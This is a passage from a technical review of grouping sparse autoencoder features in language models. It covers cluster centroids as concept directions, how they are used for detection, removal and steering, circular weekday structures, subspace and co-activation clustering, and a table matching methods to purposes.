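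An idealized case supports the argument. Suppose exactly one of n narrow features fires on each relevant token, and a smaller SAE has room for only one feature in their place. The unit direction $\mathbf{g}$ that gives the lowest reconstruction error is the one that maximizes

$$\sum_i e_i\,(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)^2, \qquad e_i = \mathbb{E}[f_i^2]$$

If the energies $e_i$ are equal and all pairwise cosines have the same positive value, the solution is exactly the plain centroid. If the energies differ, the solution is a mean weighted by $e_i\,(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)$, so the energy-weighted centroid is usually a closer approximation than the plain one. With ten equal-energy features and pairwise cosines of 0.5, even the best single direction fails to reconstruct 45% of their energy.

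The argument also holds only if the narrow features replace the broad one. If a larger SAE keeps a broad feature that fires alongside the narrow ones, the broad feature can supply the shared part, and each narrow direction needs to contain only what is specific to it. The average of the narrow directions may then contain little of the broad concept.

Weekday features offer a partial test of using the centroid as a concept direction. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs range from 768 to 98,304 features. The smallest has a single weekday feature, which fires strongly on all seven days. The largest has seven features for single days and three that fire on every day. In a plot of the decoder directions along the first two principal components of the single-day features, the broad feature from the smallest SAE lies near the mean of the weekday features. Months also have a single feature in the smallest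 SAE and many specific ones in larger SAEs.

Reverse splitting predicts this, but the plot is weaker evidence than it looks. Its axes describe how the days differ from one another. If the seven directions are all equally similar to each other, their mean is perpendicular to every difference between them, so it has no component along either axis. A direction unrelated to weekdays would land in almost the same place. In a similar plot for years, single-year features from a smaller SAE appeared in the centre, perhaps because the two components didn't explain their variation.

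The weekday feature fires on the days, so it is clearly related to them, but its cosine with their centroid in the full 768-dimensional space is missing. If the seven single-day features have pairwise cosines of 0.5, a broad feature along their shared direction should have a cosine of about 0.94 with their centroid and 0.71 with each day.

The largest SAE still has broad weekday features, the three all-day ones, which complicates the argument. One of them might be a better substitute for the original feature than any centroid. A plain centroid of all ten features would give these three 30% of the weight, so it would mix broad and specific features and not cleanly test averaging specific ones.

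Years fit the argument less well because one broad feature does not split cleanly into individual years. Only the largest SAEs have more than a few single-year features, and most year features fire on ranges of years or on patterns such as the start and end of decades. Averaging would also remove most of the timeline that Leask and colleagues found, because the order of the years depends on differences between the cluster's members.

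HDBSCAN also can't rebuild a complete smaller dictionary. Halving a dictionary by merging features requires groups that average two features. With a minimum cluster size of 3, HDBSCAN can't return a pair, and it labels most features as noise. At best, the centroids could recover some of the smaller dictionary's broad features.

### Detecting the concept

A user can detect a concept by projecting the activations onto the centroid, or by adding up the activations of the cluster's members:

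$$s(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{c}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}), \qquad a(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i\in C} f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

Projection uses only one vector and doesn't require running the SAE, but it picks up interference from features outside the cluster. Ignoring reconstruction error, the score is the sum of $f_j\,(\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{c})$ over all active features. Suppose 42 features are active on a GPT-2 token, each with an activation of 10. One member of a ten-feature cluster with pairwise cosines of 0.5 adds 7.4 to the score. If the other features have random directions, their total contribution has a standard deviation of about 2.3. A threshold of 7.4 would then produce roughly 700 false alarms per million tokens, which is too many for a rare concept. Summing the members' activations avoids this as long as the SAE keeps them at zero on unrelated text.

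But the sum leaves out any relevant feature outside the cluster. If an S cluster lacks Gemma's absorbed "short" feature, for example, the sum would omit that feature's contribution, but projection onto a good "starts with S" centroid would include it. Projection is therefore better for finding cases that the cluster misses, while summed activations are better for precise detection.

Detecting a concept in a whole passage also requires combining the scores of its tokens. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found that the highest-scoring tokens are more reliable than the average. They scored each token by its dot product with a concept vector. On one image dataset, even in the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens labelled with a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without it, but most images with the concept contained at least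 one token above that threshold.

On three text datasets, Goldberg and colleagues got F1 scores of 0.45 to 0.70 when they used only tokens above a high threshold, compared with 0.28 to 0.52 when they averaged over tokens. They trained their concept vectors on labelled examples, so the results suggest how to combine a centroid's token scores but don't show how accurate a centroid will be.

The closest test of centroids as detectors is another comparison by Bağcı and colleagues, who clustered DINOv2's raw activations and used the dot product with each centroid as a detector. They measured how well a single concept label predicts each detector's activation. HDBSCAN centroids scored 25.7 and k-means centroids 27.3, compared with 26.7 for the features of a TopK SAE and 10.5 for the model's own neurons. Centroids can therefore be about as predictable as SAE features, at least in this image model.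 But these centroids were averages of activations, rather than of a few related decoder directions selected beforehand.

### Removing the concept

To remove a centroid's direction from the activations, subtract the projection onto it:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{c}$$

Projecting out the centroid direction leaves much of the cluster in place. With ten members and pairwise cosines of 0.5, each decoder direction keeps 67% of its length. For an unweighted centroid, these remainders sum to zero. So if the members fire equally often and equally strongly, no linear readout of the remainders can be higher on average when the concept is present than when it is absent. If they don't, weighting each member in the centroid in proportion to its average activation $\mathbb{E}[f_i]$ gives the same result.

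A nonlinear readout can still recover the concept after the centroid is removed. For example, one neuron could detect what is left of Monday, another what is left of Tuesday, and so on, and a later layer could add up their outputs. Removing the centroid might therefore stop a linear probe from detecting weekdays without stopping the model from recognizing them. Ablating every feature in the cluster removes more, but still misses related features outside it. Removing a whole subspace is another option.

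Bağcı and colleagues used the subunits from their method to remove objects from a model's image captions. For each image, they asked the model whether an object was present and selected the subunits that contributed to a "yes" answer. Setting all of these to zero removed the object from 69% of captions and kept 56% of the other objects. The best SAE setting, judged by the product of these two rates, removed 53% and kept 60%. This is a good result for units built from clusters, but they switched off units selected for each image rather than projecting out a fixed centroid.

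### Comparing centroids across SAEs and layers

Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model share a coordinate system, so the cosine between their centroids is meaningful. However, averaging magnifies any weak similarity that all decoder directions share. If every pair of features has a cosine of $r_0$, the centroids of two separate groups of n features have a cosine of

$$\frac{n\,r_0}{1+(n-1)\,r_0}$$

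With a background cosine of only 0.02 between features, the centroids of two unrelated groups of twenty features would have a cosine of 0.29. A match between centroids therefore needs to be compared with matches between random groups of the same size.

Different layers of one model share a residual stream, but the model may represent a concept along different directions at different depths, so a low cosine between centroids from two layers doesn't mean that the concept is absent from one of them. Different models don't share axes, so a cosine between their centroids is meaningless without a learned mapping between their spaces, even if the models have equal width. If the widths differ, as with GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, the cosine isn't defined. Correlating the summed activations of the two clusters over the same documents avoids the problem.

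### Steering with an average

Steering with a centroid adds $\alpha\,\mathbf{c}$ to the activations, where α sets the strength. Adding every member's direction with equal strength has the same effect as using the plain centroid, apart from the total strength:

$$\sum_i \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i = \alpha\,n\,\lVert\mathbf{m}\rVert\,\mathbf{c}$$

Adding ten unit-length member directions at strength α each, with pairwise cosines of 0.5, is 7.4 times as strong as adding the unit-length centroid at strength α. Lim and colleagues propose steering away from every feature in a cluster. If that means subtracting an equal amount of each direction, it is equivalent to steering with the centroid. Comparisons between the two need vectors of equal length, because otherwise they will mostly measure the difference in strength.

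The usual alternative is a difference of means. It subtracts the model's average activation on text without a concept from its average on text with it. In terms of SAE features, with bars for averages over the two sets of text, the resulting vector is

$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_j \big(\bar f_j^{\,+} - \bar f_j^{\,-}\big)\,\mathbf{d}_j + \text{reconstruction error}$$

A plain centroid is a similar sum, but its weights come from clustering instead of labeled text. Features in the cluster get equal weights, and all others get zero. The difference of means can include relevant features that HDBSCAN classifies as noise, and it can give features negative weights. It also includes any accidental difference between the two sets of text, such as length or style.

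In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce these accidental differences. Their method uses labelled examples to find the features whose activations best separate the two sets, multiplies those activations by a factor of 10 to 100, and then computes the difference of means. In the formula above, this multiplies the weights of the selected features by the same factor.

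On Llama-3.1-8B, the method increased the success rate of difference-of-means steering for all six concepts. The success rate is the share of outputs with the desired behaviour, minus the same share without steering. It rose from 20% to 36% for political speech but only from 28% to 30% for corrigibility. Zhao and colleagues used 50 prompts per concept, so a gain of 2 percentage points corresponds to one answer, and five of the six gains correspond to three answers or fewer. The method could also select as many as 50,000 of the SAE's 131,072 features, and a set that large doesn't resemble a cluster. The results give some support to reweighting SAE features for steering, but the method selects features using labels, which HDBSCAN doesn't have.

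Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* whether clustering before averaging improves a steering vector. For each of 20 concepts, they used five pairs of contrasting prompts and 100 questions, which gave 500 difference vectors per layer. The usual steering vector is the average of all 500. For the clustered version, they kept only the largest group of prompt pairs whose average directions had cosine similarities above 0.7 with one another. A language model judged the outputs, and the combined score runs from 0 to 100.

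| Comparison | Effect of clustering on the score |
|---|---|
| Hallucination in Gemma 2 2B, same layer and strength | +0.76 on average, better in 67% of runs |
| Hallucination in Gemma 3 27B, same layer and strength | −1.34 |
| Average effect, unrestricted search for the best layer | −0.04 |
| Average effect, search restricted to promising layers | +0.10 |

Clustering therefore made almost no difference on average. In Gemma 2 2B, the excluded prompt pairs had made the output incoherent at high strengths. In Gemma 3 27B, removing the outliers seems to have reduced useful diversity. Robertson and colleagues recommend a small trial before using clustered vectors, and only 6 of 60 combinations of concept and model passed theirs. The result shows that a tighter group doesn't automatically give a better average, but it is weak evidence about HDBSCAN because their clustering rule was a fixed cosine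 cutoff on five prompt pairs.

Another of their experiments gives more support to averaging itself. For eight concepts in Gemma 3 27B, they steered with the axis along which the directions for different questions varied most, instead of with the mean. The score was on average 18.8 points lower than with the mean, and the axis seemed unable to produce the desired behaviour at all.

Robertson and colleagues also compared averaging the raw difference vectors with scaling each to length one before averaging, which is similar to the choice between energy weights and a plain mean. In Gemma 3 27B, scaling improved results for 12 of 20 concepts. The largest gain was 6.5 points, for a concept about the Golden Gate Bridge, where a few vectors were about ten times as long as the rest. The researchers recommend scaling as the default only for that model, so this is modest evidence for starting with a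 plain centroid.

Averages generally worked less well when a concept's direction varied more between questions. Across the 60 combinations, the correlation between this variation and the best score was −0.46. A loose SAE cluster might have the same problem, since one vector has to represent members that point in quite different directions.

### The experiment that would settle it

None of these works steers a model with the centroid of an HDBSCAN cluster of decoder directions and compares it with both the best single member and a difference of means. A suitable experiment could use Gemma-2-2B and its ready-made SAEs:

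1. Run HDBSCAN on the decoder directions and draw 40 clusters at random from those that pass an intruder test. For each one, write a concept label and collect text with and without the concept before steering anything.
2. Build the three centroids, the vector for each member and the difference of means, all with the same length. As a control, add the centroid of a random group with the same number of features and similar firing rates.
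3. Choose the best member and the strength of every vector on one set of prompts, then compare them on another. If the same prompts served both purposes, the best of ten members would look good partly by luck.
4. Add each vector at the same layer, and have judges who don't know which vector produced an output score it for the concept and for coherence. Compare concept scores at the same minimum level of coherence.
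5. Count how much of the concept appears in the outputs. A Monday feature could score well on weekdays just by making the model write "Monday" repeatedly, while a successful weekday centroid should produce several different days.

The experiment should cover SAEs from several layers, because Robertson and colleagues found that the best layer for steering depends on the concept. If the difference between the centroid and the best member has a standard deviation of 10 points across clusters, testing 40 clusters would give about an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of 4.4 points.

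The experiment could also test the shared-direction model. For ten members with pairwise cosines of 0.3, the model predicts that the centroid has a cosine of 0.90 with the shared direction and each member has 0.55, so averaging should help a lot. At pairwise cosines of 0.9, the values are 0.99 and 0.95, so the centroid should have almost no advantage. If the centroid beats the random control but not the best member, using that member is simpler. If the difference of means beats both the centroid and the best member, centroids are mainly useful for concepts that have no labelled text.

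## When another grouping method or a subspace fits better

A centroid fails most clearly when the members of a cluster lie on a circle. Suppose an SAE has one feature for each day of the week, and each decoder direction combines a part common to all weekdays with a position on a circle:

$$\mathbf{d}_j = 0.8\,\mathbf{s} + 0.6\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi j}{7}\,\mathbf{u} + \sin\tfrac{2\pi j}{7}\,\mathbf{v}\right)$$

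The vectors $\mathbf{s}$, $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are perpendicular and have unit length, and j runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. Neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.86, and days three apart have 0.32. Over the whole week the circular parts cancel, so the centroid is exactly $\mathbf{s}$. Every day has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the centroid, so the cluster looks coherent. But because all seven values are the same, projecting an activation onto the centroid can show that a token is a day of the week but not which one. That information lies in the plane of $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, so keeping it requires a subspace (all linear combinations of a few directions) instead of a single vector.

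### Rebuilding activations from one cluster

Real models contain such circles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found them with a pipeline that starts from clusters of SAE features:

1. Cluster the decoder directions by cosine similarity.
2. Run the SAE on many tokens, set every feature outside one cluster to zero, and decode what remains. Skip tokens on which no member of the cluster fires.
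3. Plot the rebuilt activations along their principal components and look for structure, either by eye or with a statistical test.

For a cluster C, the second step computes

$$\mathbf{z}_C(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i\in C} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Plotting these sums shows more than plotting the decoder directions, because the sums also depend on how strongly each feature fires and which features fire together. HDBSCAN clusters would work in the first step too.

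Engels and colleagues used spectral clustering to divide about 25,000 features from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters, and they inspected roughly half of the clusters. Spectral clustering splits points into a preset number of groups using the eigenvectors of their similarity matrix. In three of the clusters, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century formed circles in calendar order. The circles appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the features fired, so the full shape resembles a cone. A centroid would probably keep that first component and lose the circle.

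Spectral clustering was too demanding for their Mistral-7B SAE, which has 65,536 features. Instead, they linked each feature to its two nearest neighbours, dropped links with a cosine below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters. They inspected roughly 2,000 and found days and months again but no other clear example. Changing the number of neighbours hardly mattered, but the results were sensitive to the cosine threshold. All the features merged into one group if it was too low, and every feature ended up alone if it was too high.

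### Testing whether the structure splits into simpler parts

A cluster that fills a plane may consist of two one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues call a two-dimensional structure reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude are roughly independent, while dog breeds that each had their own direction would never be active together.

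To measure independence, they use the separability index, the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations θ:

$$S = \min_{\theta}\, I(a_\theta;\,b_\theta)$$

The mutual information between a and b is zero if knowing a reveals nothing about b. For points on a circle, it is well above zero at every rotation, because a point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions.

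The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around any straight line. Engels and colleagues set the band's half-width to a tenth of the points' typical distance from the line. If two equally common features are perpendicular and never fire together, a line along one of them contains half the points, so the index is at least 0.5. For seven equally common points at the corners of a heptagon, no band contains more than two, so the index is 2/7, or about 0.29.

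An irreducible structure should have a high separability index (S) and a low mixture index. When Engels and colleagues ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by S × (1 − mixture index), weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. With a different way of combining the scores, months came 105th. They had already found all three circles by eye, so the ranking checks the tests against known cases and suggests that the tests can shorten a manual search. But most of the other high-scoring clusters had no clear interpretation, and Engels and colleagues don't know whether they failed to understand these clusters or few such structures exist.

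### Whether models use the circle

Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" to test whether the circles affect a model's answers. Mistral-7B answered 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems correctly. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, where guessing would give about 7 and 12, so it apparently can't use its weekday circle for this arithmetic.

They then intervened on Mistral-7B at layer 8, using the plane they had found by clustering SAE features. On the token for the starting day, they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the part of the activation outside the plane with its average over the prompts. The score is the logit of the original answer minus that of the answer for the new day, so a negative score means the new answer had the higher logit.

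| Source of the plane, both from layer 8 | Score at layer 8 | Score at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered SAE features | −2.01 | −2.32 |
| Activations on the task prompts | −2.58 | 0.03 |

The plane from the task prompts worked slightly better in its own layer but failed two layers earlier, where the SAE plane still worked. This is good evidence that a cluster's subspace can capture something the model uses. Adding a centroid could not produce this change at any strength, because it pushes equally toward all seven days. The method needed labels because Engels and colleagues had to learn where each day lies within the plane. Averaging out the rest of the activation removed any competing information about the original day, so the experiment shows that the plane is sufficient but not that the model relies on it alone.

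### Why one structure becomes many features

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* gives two reasons why an SAE would divide a circle among many features.

One reason is the limit on how many features can fire. Take a circle of radius 1 and require an error of at most 0.1. If only one feature may fire on each token, its direction can serve points up to 5.7 degrees away on either side, so covering the circle takes 32 features. If two may fire together, three directions 120 degrees apart reconstruct every point exactly. For a structure of radius t in d dimensions, with at most k features active and an allowed error of ε, the paper proves that the number of features N satisfies

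$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k} \quad \text{for } k<d$$

where C doesn't depend on ε. With one active feature and three dimensions, making the error ten times smaller raises this minimum a hundredfold.

The sparsity penalty is the other reason. As with absorption, the penalty is smaller when one dedicated feature fires than when two fire together, so extra features lower the loss even when the existing ones can already reconstruct everything.

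The second argument doesn't cover TopK SAEs, but an experiment with them on synthetic data suggests the same conclusion. Reducing the number of active features from 64 to 32 raised the number of features sharing a typical 16-dimensional structure from about 32 to 647, while the number for four-dimensional structures stayed at about 8. Reconstruction also got worse, so 32 active features may just have been too few to represent the larger structures.

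Published SAEs show a milder version of this. At the median ratios given earlier, 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral-7B, a cluster of 12 features needs five or six dimensions in GPT-2 and about seven in Mistral-7B to cover 80% of its variance. Typical clusters therefore need more dimensions than a circle. If the analysis subtracted the mean first, as principal component analysis normally does, these counts exclude the centroid's direction.

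Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which SAE features can cover a curved structure, and each has different consequences for grouping:

| Coverage | What the features do | What a grouping method can use |
|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | the same few features fire everywhere on the structure | strong co-activation, though the directions may be perpendicular |
| Shattering | each feature fires on its own small stretch | features that avoid one another, with similar directions only for close neighbours |
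| Dilution | many features overlap, some broad and some narrow | a mixture of both patterns |

On synthetic data made from known shapes, letting more features fire at once moved an SAE from shattering through compact capture to dilution. Tests of five kinds of SAE trained on Llama-3.1-8B found dilution. Most of these SAEs represented calendar years with some features that track the decade and others that fire on every year ending in a particular digit. A cluster for the 1980s would miss the final-digit features because they belong equally to every decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an account of the research by Goodfire, the company behind it, gives the example of temperature, where one feature fires for cold weather and another for extreme heat.

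When Engels and colleagues trained a small SAE with ten features on a single circle, the feature directions spread around the circle, and none had a natural position. This fits the synthetic experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, in which SAEs found the same plane on each run but divided it differently.

### Choosing a centroid or a subspace

The usual coherence scores can't distinguish a circle from a cluster of equally similar features. For example, they can't distinguish the weekday circle from seven features whose pairwise cosines all equal 0.58, if one feature fires on each token, always at the same strength. A cluster's energy is the average squared length of $\mathbf{z}_C$.

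| | Weekdays on a circle | Seven equally similar features |
|---|---|---|
| Average pairwise cosine | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Cosine of each member with the centroid | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Energy along the centroid | 64% | 64% |
| Energy along the best two further directions | 36% | 12% |
| Total for three dimensions | 100% | 76% |

The circle and the equally similar features have the same values in the first three rows. They differ in how the 36% of the energy that the centroid leaves out is distributed. On the circle, two directions contain all of it. For the equally similar features, it spreads evenly over six directions, so two of them contain only a third.

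This suggests a rule:

- To detect a concept or steer toward it in general, use the centroid, whatever the shape of the cluster.
- To tell the members apart or move from one to another, remove the centroid's part and measure the remainder. If it has no structure, q directions hold a share of q/(n − 1) in a cluster of n features. Use a subspace if a few directions hold much more than that.
- If the remainder has no such structure and the differences still matter, keep the individual features.

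For the weekday circle, n is 7 and q is 2, so the baseline is 33%. The actual share is 100%. The baseline also helps prevent misreading scores for small clusters, since three features always fit into the centroid and two further directions, which makes their perfect score uninformative.

Real activations are less regular, so the best two directions will usually exceed the baseline. Comparing a cluster with random groups of the same size shows how much of the excess is normal. If one feature in the cluster fires far more than the others, rescaling them all to equal energy stops it from determining the result.

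A subspace also requires the user to choose a target within it, whereas a centroid only requires choosing how strongly to push. If the concept forms a circle, most points in its plane aren't on the circle. Bhalla and colleagues avoid this problem by moving activations between the averages for two known values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, which again requires labelled examples. The probabilities of the relevant words changed smoothly along the way.

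### Clustering features by subspace

HDBSCAN groups features whose directions are close together, so it can miss features that share a plane but point different ways within it. K-subspace clustering looks for shared subspaces directly. Like k-means, it alternates between assigning features and updating the clusters, but each cluster has a low-dimensional subspace instead of a centroid. If $\mathbf{P}_c$ projects onto the subspace of cluster c, feature i goes to the cluster with the smallest

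$$\lVert \mathbf{d}_i - \mathbf{P}_c\,\mathbf{d}_i \rVert^2$$

Subspace clustering can group two opposite directions because they lie in the same subspace, while HDBSCAN places them as far apart as possible. However, any two directions define a plane, so a good fit is meaningful only when a cluster has clearly more members than its subspace has dimensions. Subspace clustering also assigns every feature to a cluster, even those unrelated to any others.

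*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* applies this method to the 16,384 features of a Gemma-2-9B SAE. It searches for triangles and similar shapes whose corners represent distinct states, such as first-person or third-person text, and whose other points represent the model's uncertainty about which state applies. After clustering, a neural network fits a shape to the activations rebuilt from each group. Thirteen groups of 4 to 26 features passed the screening. When the features were split at random into groups of the same sizes, only three passed.

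A group could look triangular only because its features cover different regions. The main test is therefore whether a position within the shape predicts the model's next-token probabilities better than the group's best single feature. Five of the thirteen groups passed this test, either near the corners or in the interior, and none of the three random control groups did. This is encouraging, but there were only three controls, and two of them had 47 and 51 features, about twice as many as the largest real group.

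Steering gave weaker evidence because the random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36, a range that overlaps with the scores of most real groups. The best real group scored 0.42, and its six features seem to represent grammatical person. This group passed the prediction test near the corners but failed in the interior, where a genuine mixture of states should matter most. K-subspace clustering can suggest multidimensional groups, but it hasn't yet shown that a language model uses them as beliefs.

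### Training groups or hierarchies into the SAE

Subspace-aware SAEs learn the groups during training. The GPT-2 version has 4,096 groups of six directions and lets 20 groups fire on each token. Features within an active group can combine freely without counting against sparsity, so training no longer rewards splitting a circle. A further penalty reduces the number of dimensions a group uses when fewer than six are enough.

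The paper compares this design with three standard SAEs that have the same number of decoder directions and the same training data:

| Measure | Subspace-aware SAE | Best standard SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the member of a concept family, such as which weekday | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Average absorption in concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Full absorption in the first-letter task (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
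| Model performance kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy of written explanations | 83.2% | 88.4% |

In the first row, each SAE is limited to six directions per family. This limit accounts for part of the gap because it puts a standard SAE with a separate feature for each country or animal at a disadvantage. The lower explanation score is a drawback for anyone who wants readable labels. A learned subspace can also be broader than a subconcept, as with one GPT-2 group that responds to days, months, years and seasons together.

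The groups affect the output. In Mistral-7B, removing one group's subspace lowered the total probability of month names from 86% to 41% on prompts that called for a month, while removing a random subspace left it at 86%.

Matryoshka and tree SAEs address a different problem. Their built-in hierarchy puts broad and narrow features in one dictionary, so a user doesn't have to reconstruct the broad ones afterwards. In the same comparison, the Matryoshka SAE had the least family absorption of the three standard designs and the best explanations, but not the least full absorption in the first-letter task. Subspace-aware and hierarchical SAEs both require retraining.

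### Grouping by co-activation

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, grouped features by co-activation at a very coarse scale. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2B and counted two features as co-occurring if both fired in the same 256-token block. They then used spectral clustering to divide about 16,000 features into groups they call lobes, by analogy with the brain. With two lobes, one was active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one mainly for scientific papers.

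Li and colleagues compared these lobes with clusters based on decoder cosines. Of the five co-activation measures they tried, the phi coefficient, which is Pearson correlation applied to whether features fire, gave the closest match. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above that for shuffled labels. A classifier that predicted a feature's lobe from its decoder direction was 74 standard deviations more accurate than one given random directions. Direction and topic are therefore related in this language model, unlike in Kendiukhov's Geneformer dictionaries. These figures don't measure how strongly they are related, since with 16,000 features even a weak relationship would be far from chance. Lobes are much broader than subconcepts, so they are more useful for dividing a dictionary before a finer analysis.

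Feature families are narrower groupings that link a broad parent feature to more specific children. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses co-activation to find them in SAEs trained on text embeddings. Conditional probabilities show which feature is the parent. If a parent fires on 1,000 texts and a child on 100 of them, the parent fires in 100% of the child's texts, but the child fires in only 10% of the parent's. A flat HDBSCAN cluster doesn't show which features are parents and which are children. Absorption hides these links, as it does for the "short" feature in Gemma.

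*Compositionality and Ambiguity* (Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, 2024) found groups of co-occurring features in GPT-2 whose joint activations map out interpretable subspaces. Co-activation can therefore also reveal multidimensional groups, as long as the features overlap.

The choice of threshold matters as much here as it does for decoder cosines. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, trained an SAE on a model that plans a car's path from a single camera. They kept 258 features that fired on between 0.5% and 50% of scenes, linked pairs whose firing had a correlation of at least a chosen threshold, and treated connected groups of three or more as clusters:

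| Correlation threshold | Cluster sizes | Features left out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 238 | 20 |
| 0.35 | 64, 36, 34, 27 | 97 |
| 0.40 | 43, 29, 27, 23, 3, 3 | 130 |

At a correlation threshold of 0.35, the clusters corresponded to slow straight driving, slow left turns, fast straight driving and slow right turns. Gagvani and colleagues checked these clusters with modularity maximization, which looks for groups with more internal links than expected by chance and needs no correlation threshold. It gave 94.3% of the features the same label as the first method, so the clusters are not just a product of the threshold. However, both methods used the same correlations and would share any flaw in them.

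The clusters also identified whether the planned route went straight, left or right with 98.3% accuracy. However, the route is one of the model's inputs, as is the car's recent motion. The result therefore shows that clustering can recover variables the model certainly contains, but it is weaker evidence that clustering would find a concept that was not supplied as an input.

Features that cover separate parts of a circle need a method that also counts avoidance. Bhalla and colleagues use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. Write $s_i = 1$ if feature i fires and −1 if it doesn't. The model gives each combination of firing features a probability

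$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The terms $h_i$ account for how often each feature fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two features fire together more than the rest of the model explains, and negative if they fire together less. A strong coupling of either sign is a reason to group the two features.

Avoidance is hard to detect between rare features. In the earlier corpus of 10 million tokens, the Monday feature fires 500 times and the Tuesday feature 400 times. If they fired independently, we would expect them to overlap on only 0.02 tokens, so finding no overlap is no evidence of avoidance. But if the dictionary also has a general weekday feature that fires on those 900 tokens, we would expect 222 overlaps if the two features fired independently within them, and finding none is striking. The method should therefore work best when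 an SAE has both broad and narrow features for a concept.

Bhalla and colleagues tested five similarity measures on nine Llama-3.1-8B features, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the three concepts most clearly, while decoder cosine and Pearson correlation failed. Nine features are too few to establish which measure works best, especially since Engels and colleagues recovered weekdays from decoder cosines in two other models. The Ising method also found a group nobody had been looking for, whose features concern measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still regard grouping features after training as a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the couplings less clear.

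### K-means on features

K-means assigns every feature to a cluster, which makes it useful for building a complete, browsable index of a dictionary but makes its centroids poor concept directions.

Li and colleagues used k-means to cluster the differences between pairs of vectors. If the difference between Austria and Vienna resembles the one between Switzerland and Bern, both should fall into one cluster for "capital of". Their search through SAE features found mostly noise. To find out why, they studied the model's early activations and saw that irrelevant properties such as word length distorted the differences. Removing the directions for those properties made the clusters much clearer, but this required word pairs with known relationships.

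### Matching the method to the purpose

| Purpose | Method | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Find tight families in an existing SAE and leave other features out | HDBSCAN on decoder directions | misses loose families and labels most features as noise |
| Get one direction for a broad concept | centroid of a tested HDBSCAN cluster | loses the differences between members |
| Tell members apart or move between them | activations rebuilt from one cluster, then a subspace | few known examples, and steering needs labels |
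| Find features that share a subspace but point different ways | k-subspace clustering | assigns every feature and needs random controls |
| Divide a dictionary by topic | spectral clustering on co-activation within text blocks | needs a corpus and gives very broad groups |
| Link broad features to narrow ones | feature families from conditional co-activation | absorption hides some links |
| Find curved structures whose features overlap or avoid one another | Ising couplings | little testing so far, and rare features have too little data |
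| Put every feature into a browsable index | k-means | groups unrelated features |
| Study multidimensional concepts with a new SAE | subspace-aware SAE | retraining, and slightly worse reconstruction and explanations |
| Have broad and narrow features in one dictionary | Matryoshka or tree SAE | retraining, and a hierarchy that the model may not use |
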